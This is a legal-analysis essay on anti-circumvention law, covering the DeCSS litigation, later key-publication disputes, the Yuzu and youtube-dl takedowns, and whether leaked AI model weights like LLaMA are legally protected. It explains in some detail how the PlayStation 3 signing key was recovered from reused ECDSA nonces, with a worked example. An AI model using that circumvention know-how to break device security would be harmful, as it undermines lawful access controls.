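The evidence that DeCSS had caused piracy was thin. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a film with it and sending the film over the internet. Their expert showed that this was possible by decrypting a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes, compressing it, spending 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the pictures, and swapping it with a stranger in a chat room for *The Matrix*. The swap took about six hours. An investigator for the studios also downloaded between five and ten films, and advertisements for pirated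 copies had multiplied after DeCSS appeared. None of this shows how many people used DeCSS to pirate films. But Kaplan needed only a threat of injury, and he expected the threat to grow as internet connections became faster.

In August 2000 Kaplan barred Corley and his company from posting DeCSS on any website, supplying it in any other way, or knowingly linking to sites that had it in order to spread it. Corley had objected that an injunction would be pointless because hundreds of sites already carried the program. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he reasoned that accepting the argument would let defendants escape any injunction by getting enough other people to break the law with them. He thought a court should still stop a defendant from adding to harm that had already begun.

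### When a link counts as trafficking

The ban on linking was a response to what Corley did after a preliminary order in January 2000 barred him only from posting DeCSS. He took the program down, but he urged other people to post it and linked to their copies, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". By July his list had nearly five hundred sites.

Kaplan distinguished links by what users would find when they clicked. He saw no real difference between posting DeCSS and linking to a download that started straight away, and he took much the same view of links to pages that offered only DeCSS. Links to pages with plenty of other material were harder to judge. He wrote that it would be wrong to treat everyone who linked to the *Los Angeles Times* as a trafficker just because the newspaper's site had a copy of DeCSS somewhere. Corley's links were trafficking because he had asked for the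 copies, checked that the sites appeared to have them, and told his readers they could get the program there.

To protect ordinary linking, Kaplan set a demanding test. A claimant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the link

- know at the time that the forbidden material is on the linked site,
- know that it is circumvention technology that nobody may lawfully offer, and
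- create or keep the link for the purpose of spreading it.

He expected the ban to matter mainly for foreign websites, since the studios could sue American ones directly.

The appeals court upheld the whole order in November 2001, rejecting Corley's free-speech arguments because the order targeted what DeCSS did rather than any ideas it conveyed. It also rejected his argument that a court could ban a link only if the linker intended to cause harm. But it did not decide whether the test for banning links had to be as strict as Kaplan's, so a later court could accept weaker proof.

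### The trade secret suit in California

The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued in California on December 27, 1999, a few weeks before the studios did. It accused Andrew Bunner and many others of disclosing its trade secrets by posting DeCSS or linking to it. This was harder to prove than trafficking because the association had to show that CSS was still a secret and that someone had obtained it improperly.

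The day after Kaplan's preliminary order in New York, a California judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. He refused to ban links to it because he thought that would be too broad and burdensome. Only Bunner appealed. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that the order did not violate free speech if the trade secret claim was sound, and told the lower appeals court to decide whether it was.

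On the available evidence, legal threats did not get DeCSS off the web. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) reports that film industry lawyers sent 66 letters to websites and their hosts in November 1999, and that about 25 of the sites came down. When the association sued, it told the court that DeCSS had been on, or linked from, at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries, and that about 93 of them were still up. Programmers had been discussing how to crack CSS since at least July, and one had written on the website Slashdot that coders who had seen the algorithms "don't have a 'forget' button for their brains".

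The association couldn't show when Bunner had posted DeCSS. If CSS was already common knowledge by then, he had disclosed no secret. Even if he had, an order against disclosing it would be useless once everyone interested had the information. The court also found little evidence that Johansen had done anything improper. California law allows reverse engineering, so the association relied on a clause in Xing's licence that forbade it, but it had barely any evidence that Johansen had entered an enforceable contract.

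The ruling was about a preliminary order and didn't finally decide whether CSS was a trade secret. The court said that a brief or obscure posting might not destroy a secret, and that the person who first took the secret could still owe damages. The association had tried to drop the case before the ruling, but the court went ahead because the question was likely to come up again.

Kaplan and the California court both quoted an earlier judge who was "troubled by the notion that any Internet user" could destroy intellectual property rights by posting something online. Kaplan took this as a reason to act against Corley. The California judges shared the worry but ruled for Bunner because there was no longer a secret for trade secret law to protect, whereas the trafficking ban in Corley's case did not depend on secrecy.

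### Johansen's acquittals

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under section 145 of the criminal code, which makes it a crime to break a security measure and gain unlawful access to data. Norway did not yet have a ban like the American one on trafficking in circumvention tools, so it mattered whether the person opening the disc had a right to the data on it.

An Oslo court acquitted Johansen in January 2003, reasoning that people who had lawfully bought a DVD were entitled to watch it. The court also rejected the charge that he had helped others gain unlawful access, because lawful buyers could use DeCSS just as he had. The Borgarting Appellate Court upheld the acquittal that December in *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003). Its seven-member panel unanimously found that Johansen was free to copy DVDs he had bought legally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oslo Court OKs Personal Copying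 of DVDs*. In January 2004 the prosecutors confirmed that they would not appeal again, according to *Norway* (2004), a report by the digital rights group EDRi.

The acquittals are a poor guide to how a court would treat someone who posted DeCSS in Norway today. IRIS, a European media law newsletter, warned after the first acquittal that newer legislation might have led to a different result. In 2005 Norway banned the supply of circumvention tools, although it still let private users open lawfully acquired works on suitable equipment.

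### Whether the tool must have something to do with infringement

American courts have disagreed about how far the trafficking ban extends beyond piracy. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain made garage door openers whose remote controls sent a different code each time, and Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them. Chamberlain argued that its changing code controlled access to the copyrighted program inside the opener, and that Skylink was therefore trafficking in a tool for bypassing that control.

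The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases, ruled for Skylink. Homeowners who used its remote were running software that came with a door opener they had bought, and this did not infringe copyright. The court held that a claimant must show a reasonable relationship between the access a tool provides and the rights that copyright law protects. Otherwise, it reasoned, a manufacturer could add a little copyrighted text or code to any product, protect it with trivial encryption, and stop competitors from selling compatible parts. The court also relied on section 1201(c)(1), which preserves existing rights under copyright law, because a lock that could block all lawful use of a work would affect buyers' rights.

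In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to follow this reasoning. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft*. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used software called Warden to look for such programs and cut off players who used them. MDY designed Glider to avoid detection. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still found MDY liable for trafficking, because Warden controlled access to the live experience of the game world and Glider got around Warden.

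The Ninth Circuit relied on the wording of the two trafficking bans. The ban on tools for breaking access locks refers to "a work protected under this title", while the ban on tools for breaking copying locks refers to "a right of a copyright owner under this title". The court concluded that Congress had given owners a separate right to control access, which a supplier could violate without any connection to infringement. It acknowledged the Federal Circuit's concern about competition but did not think that concern could override the text. It left open whether fair use might ever be a defence to such a claim.

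The Ninth Circuit has the better argument about the wording. The Federal Circuit's worry is also serious, because many products now contain software that their makers can lock. DeCSS would probably be illegal under either approach, because it left users with a film they could copy without limit. The disagreement matters more for tools like Glider, whose users don't infringe anyone's copyright. Neither decision binds the other court, so the outcome may depend on where the claimant sues.

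### The European rule and Nintendo v. PC Box

The European Union's copyright directive of 2001 uses much the same three tests for a forbidden tool. It also covers advertising a tool for sale and possessing one for commercial purposes. As in the United States, the exceptions to copyright don't allow anyone to supply tools. Instead, if a lock prevents certain lawful uses and copyright owners don't voluntarily make those uses possible, the directive requires governments to ensure that the owners do.

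The main difference is that, according to a recital to the directive, legal protection for locks should be proportionate and should not prohibit devices with a commercially significant purpose other than circumvention. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this meant in *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014). Nintendo's consoles ran only games that carried a code it had approved. PC Box, an Italian retailer, sold devices that removed this restriction. It said its customers wanted to play independent software, films and music on consoles they owned, while Nintendo said the customers wanted to play pirated games.

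The court held that EU law could protect a lock that was partly in the game and partly in the console. But it told the Italian judges to consider, taking account of cost and practicality, whether Nintendo could have used a different lock that protected its games about as well and interfered less with lawful activities. They also had to look at how people used PC Box's devices, in particular how often to play unauthorised copies and how often for purposes that infringed no copyright.

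A European judge applying this test to DeCSS would have considered how many people used it for piracy and how many used it to watch their own discs on Linux. The New York trial provided no such figures. In 2015 the Milan court ruled for Nintendo despite PC Box's argument about lawful uses. It found that Nintendo's locks were proportionate and that the devices served mainly to get around them.

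## Can it be unlawful to publish a key, or a program that needs one?

DeCSS was a decryption program that relied on a key taken from a DVD player. Others have published a key with no program, or a program that doesn't work until the user finds a key. Companies have used section 1201 against both, but mostly through warning letters and settlements, so judges have had few chances to decide whether it applies.

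Copyright doesn't help a company against someone who posts a key, because it protects what an author creates, and a key is usually a random number or one computed from other numbers. Companies rely instead on the trafficking bans, which cover any "component, or part" of a technology for breaking a lock. A program for decrypting discs is useless without a key, so they argue that the key is a component of the program and that posting it online offers that component to the public.

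A defendant could object that a key does not meet the primary-purpose test, because its maker designed it to open films lawfully. A claimant could answer that whoever extracted and posted the key produced that copy to break the lock. The limited-use test is easier to meet, because a player's key has hardly any commercial use outside a licensed player except to break the lock.

Another objection comes from cases about passwords, which *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) reviews in a dispute about YouTube downloads. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a company entered a website with a password that the owner had issued to someone else. The court held that this was not circumvention, because the company had entered the password in the ordinary way and merely lacked permission to use it. If using a borrowed password is not circumvention, it is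 hard to see how posting one could be trafficking.

But in *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar defence from a company that had decrypted discs with unlicensed software. VidAngel argued that it had been given the key when it bought the disc, but the court replied that only authorised players get the keys. A leaked disc key seems closer to VidAngel's case than to the password case, because people use it in unlicensed software. No American court appears to have decided this question after a trial about a key alone.

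### The AACS key

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protected HD DVD and Blu-ray, the two high-definition formats that competed to replace the DVD. Its designers had learned from the failure of the DVD lock. They used 128-bit keys and a well-studied encryption method, and they gave the licensing body, AACS LA, a way to shut out a player whose keys had leaked. A licensed player opened a film in four steps:

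1. It used its own secret device keys to work out a processing key.
2. The processing key decrypted a media key stored on the disc.
3. The player combined the media key with an identifying number from the disc to make another key.
4. That key decrypted the title keys, which decrypted the film.

The second step let AACS LA revoke a player. A disc could carry several encrypted copies of the media key, each for a different group of players, and a player could work out the processing keys only for groups that included it. To revoke a player, AACS LA drew up new groups without it and used them on future discs, which every other player could still play. But before AACS LA had revoked anything, one processing key worked for every disc on sale.

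In December 2006 a programmer calling himself muslix64 released BackupHDDVD, a program that decrypted HD DVDs but came without keys. Users began extracting keys for individual films from software players, and in February 2007 one of them found the processing key and posted it on a forum. People still needed a program and each disc's identifying number to use it, but they no longer had to find a new key for every film.

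In April the film industry and AACS LA began sending letters to websites that had published the key, citing the anti-circumvention law and demanding that they remove the key and any links to it. One recipient was Digg, a news site whose users voted stories onto the front page. On May 1 Digg deleted stories containing the key and closed some users' accounts. Other users responded by posting and voting for more stories containing the key, until these filled the front page. That night Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, gave in and put the key in the title of a blog post, saying that users would rather see the site "go down fighting" than give way to a bigger company.

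A Google search for the number found about 9,400 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 by the next morning. Google's counts are rough, but the increase is too large to be a counting error. The letters drew attention to a number that had interested a few hobbyists, and people began printing it on T-shirts. AACS LA doesn't seem to have sued Digg or anyone else for posting it.

Revocation worked as designed, but only briefly. AACS LA revoked the software players that had leaked keys, and people who used those players had to install an update to watch new films. Discs released from late May used a new processing key. Hobbyists extracted that key from an advance copy before the discs reached shops, and someone posted it online on May 23. AACS LA could keep revoking players and changing keys for future discs, but it could not protect discs already locked with a leaked key.

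### Keys that prove where a program came from

Manufacturers also use keys to control which programs a device will run. The manufacturer signs its software with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. Anyone who obtains the private key can make the device accept their own programs.

Texas Instruments signed the operating systems of its graphing calculators with 512-bit RSA keys, the length allowed in export-grade encryption in the 1990s. In 2009 a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, worked out one of the private keys in about 73 days on a home computer. Others pooled their computers and soon had the keys for more models. Texas Instruments sent DMCA notices to people who had posted the keys.

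The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied on behalf of three bloggers, arguing that the signature check did not control access to the company's software, which anyone could already read, and only determined what the calculator would run. Texas Instruments did not sue, and the bloggers put the keys back online. The EFF had a good argument. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about printer cartridges that Saylor also discusses, the Sixth Circuit held that a check on cartridges did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory.

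Sony's PlayStation 3 used a different kind of key, which was shorter but much harder to work out, so nobody could have found one by a similar calculation. But Sony made a mistake when it signed programs. In its signature method, called ECDSA, the signer turns the program into a number z and picks a secret random number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k, and the second satisfies this equation, where d is the private key:

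s × k = z + r × d

Anyone can calculate z from the program and read r and s from the signature. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, which is not enough to find either. The signer must choose a new k every time. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow told a hackers' conference in Berlin that Sony had used the same k repeatedly. This meant that r was the same too, so two signed programs gave two equations with the same two unknowns:

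s₁ × k = z₁ + r × d

s₂ × k = z₂ + r × d

Subtracting one equation from the other removes d and leaves k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂). Substituting k into the first equation gives d = (s₁ × k − z₁) / r.

Suppose r is 7, the first program has z = 4 and s = 13, and the second has z = 10 and s = 15. Then k is −6 / −2 = 3, and the private key is (39 − 4) / 7 = 5. Actual signatures use the same algebra, but their numbers are dozens of digits long and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number.

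George Hotz, an American hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, published another of the console's private keys in January 2011. Sony sued him and members of fail0verflow on January 11 for circumvention, computer fraud and copyright infringement, among other claims. Hotz said he wanted people to be able to run their own software on consoles they owned. Sony was worried about piracy, and it had a stronger case than Texas Instruments because its checks helped keep pirated games off the console.

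Later that month the judge, Susan Illston, ordered Hotz to stop distributing the key and his tools while the case continued. In February a Twitter account that Sony used for advertising reposted the key, apparently because whoever ran the account didn't recognise it. Sony and Hotz settled in the spring. Hotz accepted a permanent injunction without admitting wrongdoing, so the court never decided whether publishing a signing key is trafficking.

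In September 2010 someone anonymously posted an even more damaging secret, the master key for HDCP, which encrypts the signal between a video player and a screen. The system's licensing body used it, a grid of 1,600 numbers taking up about 11 kilobytes, to calculate the keys for every device. HDCP had a blacklist for devices whose keys leaked, but anyone with the master key could make new device keys that looked genuine, so the blacklist was no longer much use. Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed the leak and threatened legal action against anyone who used the key to build a circumvention device. It does not seem to have sued people who merely reposted the key.

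### Yuzu and the console keys

An emulator lets an ordinary computer run games made for a console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the Ninth Circuit held that it was fair use for Connectix to copy Sony's console software while developing a PlayStation emulator. That was a copyright case, and it left open whether an emulator that had to decrypt games would be lawful.

Nintendo raised that question on February 26, 2024, when it sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, an emulator for the Nintendo Switch. Nintendo of America's *Complaint* (2024) explains that every Switch game is encrypted and comes with an encrypted title key. The console uses its own secret keys, which hackers call "prod.keys", to decrypt the title key, then uses that key to decrypt the game. Yuzu followed the same steps on a computer or an Android phone, but the user had to supply the console keys and a copy of the game.

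Tropic Haze could therefore say that it had never distributed a key. Nintendo argued that this made no difference, because Yuzu could not play a commercial Switch game without the keys and nobody could lawfully extract them from a console. Yuzu's website had instructions for users to extract the keys from their own consoles, with links to programs that did this. According to Nintendo of America, most users did not extract their own keys, and the lead developer had written that they "probably just pirate a yuzu folder with everything".

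Nintendo had better evidence of piracy than the film studios had in the DeCSS case. In May 2023, people downloaded a leaked copy of *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* more than a million times before its release on May 12. Nintendo did not say in its complaint how many of these people played it on Yuzu, but more than a fifth of the download links mentioned emulation, and the number of people paying for early versions of Yuzu doubled between May 1 and the release. These payments brought in about $30,000 a month by the time of the lawsuit.

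Tropic Haze didn't contest any of this in court. Nine days after Nintendo sued, the judge signed the *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island, 2024) that both sides had asked for. Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop distributing Yuzu and hand over its web address. Nintendo could also require it to delete its copies of the emulator, the console keys and the tools for extracting them.

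The judgment includes a finding that software which normally works only with unauthorised keys violates the trafficking ban. The finding favours Nintendo on the central question, but the judge had heard no argument against it, and other courts don't have to follow it.

Nintendo would have had a good chance at trial. Yuzu decrypted games outside the authorised console, much as VidAngel had decrypted films outside an authorised player. In the DeCSS case, the Second Circuit had held that buying a disc did not give people authority to decrypt it, so Switch owners would have found it difficult to claim a right to use their own console's keys. Tropic Haze's best defence might have been the exception for making programs work together, which had not helped Corley. Unlike him, Yuzu's developers had written their own program to run other programs, but they would still have had to show that they supplied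 it solely to make programs work together, despite what their lead developer had said about piracy.

### Thousands of copies

Many people had copied Yuzu's source code before it disappeared. In April 2024 Nintendo sent a notice to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and GitHub removed 8,535 copies in response, according to PC Gamer's *Nintendo keeps playing DMCA whack-a-mole with Yuzu Switch emulator copies on GitHub*. Any GitHub user can copy a project by clicking a button, and GitHub removed the whole network of copies together, so the number doesn't mean there were 8,535 different emulators.

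Ryujinx, the other leading Switch emulator, ended without a lawsuit. Its main developer accepted an agreement with Nintendo in 2024, and Nintendo acquired its web addresses that November. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Easily Kills 4,238 Switch Emu Repos on Yuzu Lawsuit Anniversary* describes two notices from February 2025 that led GitHub to remove copies of Ryujinx's code.

In February 2026 Nintendo sent GitHub a notice naming 13 emulators, several of them based on Yuzu or Ryujinx. The Escapist (2026) quotes Nintendo's claim that Switch emulators are "primarily designed to play Nintendo Switch games". That is true of any Switch emulator, but the statutory test is whether a tool is primarily designed to break a lock, so Nintendo also had to rely on the emulators' decryption. Wccftech's *Nintendo Once Again Brings DMCA Hammer Down on Switch Emulators* reported that the developers of Eden, then the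 most popular of the 13, had decided to fight the notice.

Nintendo has kept sending notices. Seven of them led GitHub to remove another 401 projects in August, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wipes out 400 more Switch emulator repositories on GitHub*. *Nintendo’s Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects* (Parker, 2026) reported that more than 200 followed in November. These included more copies of Yuzu and software for chips that people install in a Switch to get around its security.

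Nintendo has not had to prove any of these claims to a judge. It did win a Dutch case in September 2026, but that case was about cartridges that people can load with copied games (GamesRadar+, *Nintendo wins legal battle against Mig Switch cards in the Netherlands*). No American court appears to have ruled on a Switch emulator after hearing both sides.

### youtube-dl, a downloader with no secret key

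youtube-dl is a free program that saves videos from YouTube and many other websites. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the big record companies, told GitHub that the program was a circumvention tool, and GitHub removed it.

The dispute was about a YouTube mechanism that litigants call a "rolling cipher". Each video has a visible page address and a separate, hidden file address. YouTube scrambles part of the file address using a method it changes from time to time. The RIAA argued that the scrambling was a lock and that youtube-dl broke it. It also pointed out that the program's source code used songs by Taylor Swift and Justin Timberlake as examples for testing downloads.

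The EFF replied on the developers' behalf that youtube-dl had no secret key and decrypted nothing. YouTube sends every visitor's browser a small program that works out the file address, and youtube-dl ran that program as a browser would. The developers removed the songs from their tests. GitHub restored the project in November, and GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023) attributes the decision to complaints from programmers and new facts about how youtube-dl worked. The RIAA did not sue GitHub over the decision.

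In Germany, however, the regional court in Hamburg ruled in March 2023 against Uberspace, a small company that hosted youtube-dl's website, in a case brought by three record companies. Uberspace said it would appeal.

The American case that has gone furthest began in 2020, when Yout, a downloading website, sued the RIAA for a ruling that it was not breaking the law. A federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the case in 2022 because Yout's own account of its service failed to show that it did not circumvent a lock. He reasoned that a lock can be effective even if people can get around it, according to Complete Music Update (2022). Yout appealed to the Second Circuit. It argues that nothing restricts access to the videos because anyone with a browser can watch them, according to Van der Sar's *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers* (2025). The RIAA answers that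 permission to watch a stream does not include the right to download the file. The appeals court had not ruled by spring 2026, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*.

### The new cases against people who use downloaders

Copyright owners have since turned to people who download videos. Early in 2026 a magistrate judge in California let a YouTube creator pursue a claim against another creator who had allegedly downloaded his videos to make reaction clips. The judge said the claimant had "adequately pled" that the rolling cipher controls access, as quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026), which means only that he could try to prove it. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* overstated this as a finding that the cipher does control access.

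Most of the other defendants are AI companies. In August 2026 Saylor allowed record companies to add a circumvention claim to their case against Suno, an AI music generator. Suno had admitted using youtube-dl and a later version, YT-DLP, to collect recordings from YouTube for training. Hellerstein (2026) describes a similar claim against Udio, a rival. In October judges refused to dismiss suits against Apple and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, over videos allegedly taken from YouTube to train AI models, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* and Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* (2026).

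Suno's main defence is that the cipher is a lock on copying rather than on access. Section 1201 does not ban breaking a copying lock, so if Suno is right, it would be liable only for any copyright infringement. Saylor was not persuaded by the argument that YouTube is free to watch. He reasoned that the encryption on DVDs would still have controlled access to the films if the studios had given away a licensed player with every disc. The issue was whether YouTube's own video player was the only readily available way to reach the recordings, and whether the player had to go through the cipher to do so.

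He also wanted evidence of whether the downloaders use a key that YouTube issues, which would resemble using the borrowed password, or bypass the cipher. He thought they might also fall into "a gray area in between". As the EFF describes it, youtube-dl is close to the password case, although it leaves a file on the user's computer, which YouTube's player is designed not to do.

Even if Suno's defence succeeded, it would not help the developers of youtube-dl much, because the trafficking bans cover tools for both kinds of lock. The developers would still have to show that the program does not circumvent the cipher, or that it meets none of the three tests for a forbidden tool.

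## Does anyone own a model's weights?

The film studios, Nintendo and the record companies all owned copyright in the works they protected with digital locks. A company that trains an AI model may not own copyright in the weights. If it doesn't, it has few ways to stop a stranger from distributing them.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It released under an open-source licence the code for running them, but gave the weights only to researchers and organisations that applied and were approved, for non-commercial use. On March 3 someone put the weights on BitTorrent, and a link soon appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta said it would keep publishing its AI research despite the leak, according to Fortune (2023).

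Shawn Presser, a researcher writing as shawwn, noticed that the leaker had accidentally included the personal download link Meta had sent them, and that it still worked (*llama-dl*, 2023). He posted a script on GitHub that used the link to fetch all four models in about 19 minutes. When Meta closed the link, he copied the weights to a storage service and pointed the script there. He thought it might technically be illegal to use someone else's private link, but doubted that Meta would pursue people for using a model it advertised as open source.

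Meta sent a takedown notice to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and on March 20 it sent one to GitHub about Presser's project. In the GitHub notice, Meta (2023) identified its property only by the name LLaMA and a link to the blog post announcing the model. It didn't mention the weights, though it presumably meant them, since anyone could already use the code. It called itself "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" and complained of "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". The vaguer alternatives added nothing, because a takedown notice under section 512 has to be about copyright infringement.

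GitHub removed Presser's project and every copy users had made of it, 403 repositories (project folders) in all. An archived version of the project contains a page of explanation and the script, but no weights. Most of the 403 probably had the same contents, so they resembled Corley's links to DeCSS more than his posting of the program.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that Meta eventually gave up sending these notices as people began to contest them and copies spread. SourcePulse's listing for *llama-dl* shows the project on GitHub again about three years after Presser created it.

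The dispute is over because Meta began releasing its weights on purpose. From July 2023 anyone who accepted its licence could download Llama 2 and use it commercially, subject to a list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) expressly includes "trained model weights" in the licensed material. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a stronger model it had launched in hosted form five days earlier. The Apache licence has no commercial restrictions, so a company that releases weights under it gives up most of the control that ownership would have given it. Ownership still matters to companies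 that keep their weights private or attach stricter terms.

### The argument against copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, argue that American law probably gives developers no copyright in weights. Their main argument has three steps:

1. Copyright protects only what a human being has authored.
2. An automatic process sets the value of each weight.
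3. People choose the data and the design, but those choices don't determine the values closely enough to make anyone their author.

The leading case on human authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that he said his computer system had made on its own, and he named the system as the author. A federal judge ruled against him in 2023, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in March 2025 that the author must be human. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the system, but the appeals court declined to consider this argument because he had raised it too late. An AI developer would make much the same claim, so *Thaler* supports the first step of the argument without settling the third.

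Few people would dispute the second step. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired result, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody chooses the individual values, and an engineer who opened the finished file could not say what most of them do.

The third step is the easiest to challenge. Henderson and Lemley rely on the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance about pictures and text made with AI. The Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and said a human must have had "creative control" over the result. A developer's influence on the weights is arguably even less direct. For example, to give a model a particular political outlook, researchers collect texts that express it and train the model on them until its answers shift, without choosing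 the value of any weight themselves.

A developer could reply that a camera is automatic too. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and lighting. A developer also makes many choices before training begins. However, the photographer could picture the result beforehand, and his choices are visible in the portrait, while a developer's choices show only in how the model behaves. Pointing to that behavior as evidence of authorship makes the weights look more like a method of operation, and the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection.

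### Compiled programs and compressed recordings

Object code seems to be a good counterexample, because an appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copyright protects it even though a compiler produces it automatically and hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the object code. In training, the developer's code directs the process but isn't translated into the weights, and the data that shape the weights come mostly from other people.

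They acknowledge that someone who downloads a model copies the entire file, which helps developers. In cases where courts have refused to protect functional parts of software, the defendant had generally copied one element, such as an interface, and written the rest. But if copyright doesn't protect any of the file, copying all of it is no more unlawful than copying part of it.

A Hacker News user called mitthrowaway2 compared weights to an MP3, which is also a compressed file made by a machine and is plainly subject to copyright. The comparison doesn't help developers, because the copyright in an MP3 belongs to whoever owns the song and the recording, and compressing them doesn't create a new one. If weights are a compressed copy of the training data, the claim to them belongs to the people who created that data, many of whom are already suing AI companies.

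A company could avoid that problem by training a model to memorise works the company owns, then claiming that anyone who copies the model copies those works. Henderson and Lemley think companies are unlikely to try this, because companies have been telling courts that their models do not store the works they were trained on. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that a company can claim copyright based on its selection of training data, as an anthology's editor can for a selection of poems. Developers mostly collect whatever they can from the web and filter it automatically, and the finished model doesn't reproduce the selection.

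The case against copyright seems strong for a large language model, but it is weaker for a small model trained on material that its developer created and carefully arranged, particularly if the developer also edited the model's behaviour by hand. No American court appears to have ruled on either kind of model. A guide for lawyers, Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), also says that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, or for a patent, because they are only numbers.

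### How China, Britain and the European Union differ

A Chinese court has protected a model's weights without treating them as a copyrighted work. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, introduced an effect that turned users' faces into comic-book characters, using a model it had trained on artists' drawings and matching real-life images. Seven weeks later Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its own app, and Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan.

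The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal in March 2025. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains that the court relied on article 2 of China's unfair competition law, not on copyright. The two models had almost the same architecture and closely matching internal data, and Yiruike did not adequately show that it had developed its model independently. The court held that Yiruike had gained an unfair advantage by using the results of Douyin's investment. In September China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, listed the ruling as a "typical case", according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). It publishes these lists to make lower courts' decisions more consistent.

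The ruling is useful against a rival business, but it would be hard to apply to a hobbyist who shares a leaked file for free. An American developer would also struggle to bring a similar claim. Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", most state-law claims based on copying. Henderson and Lemley note that it does so even when copyright doesn't protect what the defendant copied.

British law is unusual in recognising copyright in some works with no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. A company that trained a model would seem to fit that description, but it would still have to show that the weights are original and are a literary work or another kind the section covers. British courts now test originality by looking for the author's own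 creative choices, which is hard to reconcile with a work that has no human author. In March 2026 the government proposed abolishing this protection, AIMultiple reports, but it remains in force until Parliament changes the law.

The European Union has a separate right for databases, and *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Sousa e Silva, 2024) raises the possibility that it covers weights. The right doesn't require creativity. If the maker of a database invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents, the maker can stop others from taking a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years.

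Weights fit this definition badly. A database has to be a collection of independent items that users can access individually, but a single weight means nothing without the others. Training also creates the weights, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about lists of racehorses, that only money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. The right is limited to makers based in the EU, so it might help Mistral but wouldn't help Meta's American parent company.

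### Trade secrets

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can sue someone who steals them under trade secret law, even without a copyright. That law roughly requires that the information be valuable because rivals don't have it and that the company try to keep it secret, and both are true of these weights. Meta might have had a trade secret claim against whoever leaked LLaMA, but it would have had to show that it took reasonable care to keep the weights secret even though it was sending them to outside researchers.

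It would have had a much weaker claim against people who downloaded the torrent later, because by then the weights had spread widely, as DeCSS had when the California court ruled for Andrew Bunner. Deliberately publishing weights gives up the secret altogether. As Henderson and Lemley point out, a secrecy claim over publicly shared material depends on a contract that requires people to keep it secret, whereas an open-weight licence is meant to let people pass the model on.

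### Encrypted weights

A developer can also put an encrypted model inside an app or device, which decrypts the weights when it needs them. But section 1201 protects only locks on copyrighted works. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, breaking the encryption to get them or publishing the key doesn't by itself violate the section.

The developer might get around this by encrypting the weights together with the program that runs them. Henderson and Lemley think that program could well qualify for copyright, although that copyright is of little use against someone who copied only the weights, because other programs can usually run them. If both are in the same package, breaking the encryption also gives access to a protected work. The Ninth Circuit might accept a claim on that basis, given its ruling in the *World of Warcraft* case. The Federal Circuit would probably be more sceptical, because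 the package would resemble the locked products it warned about in the garage door case.

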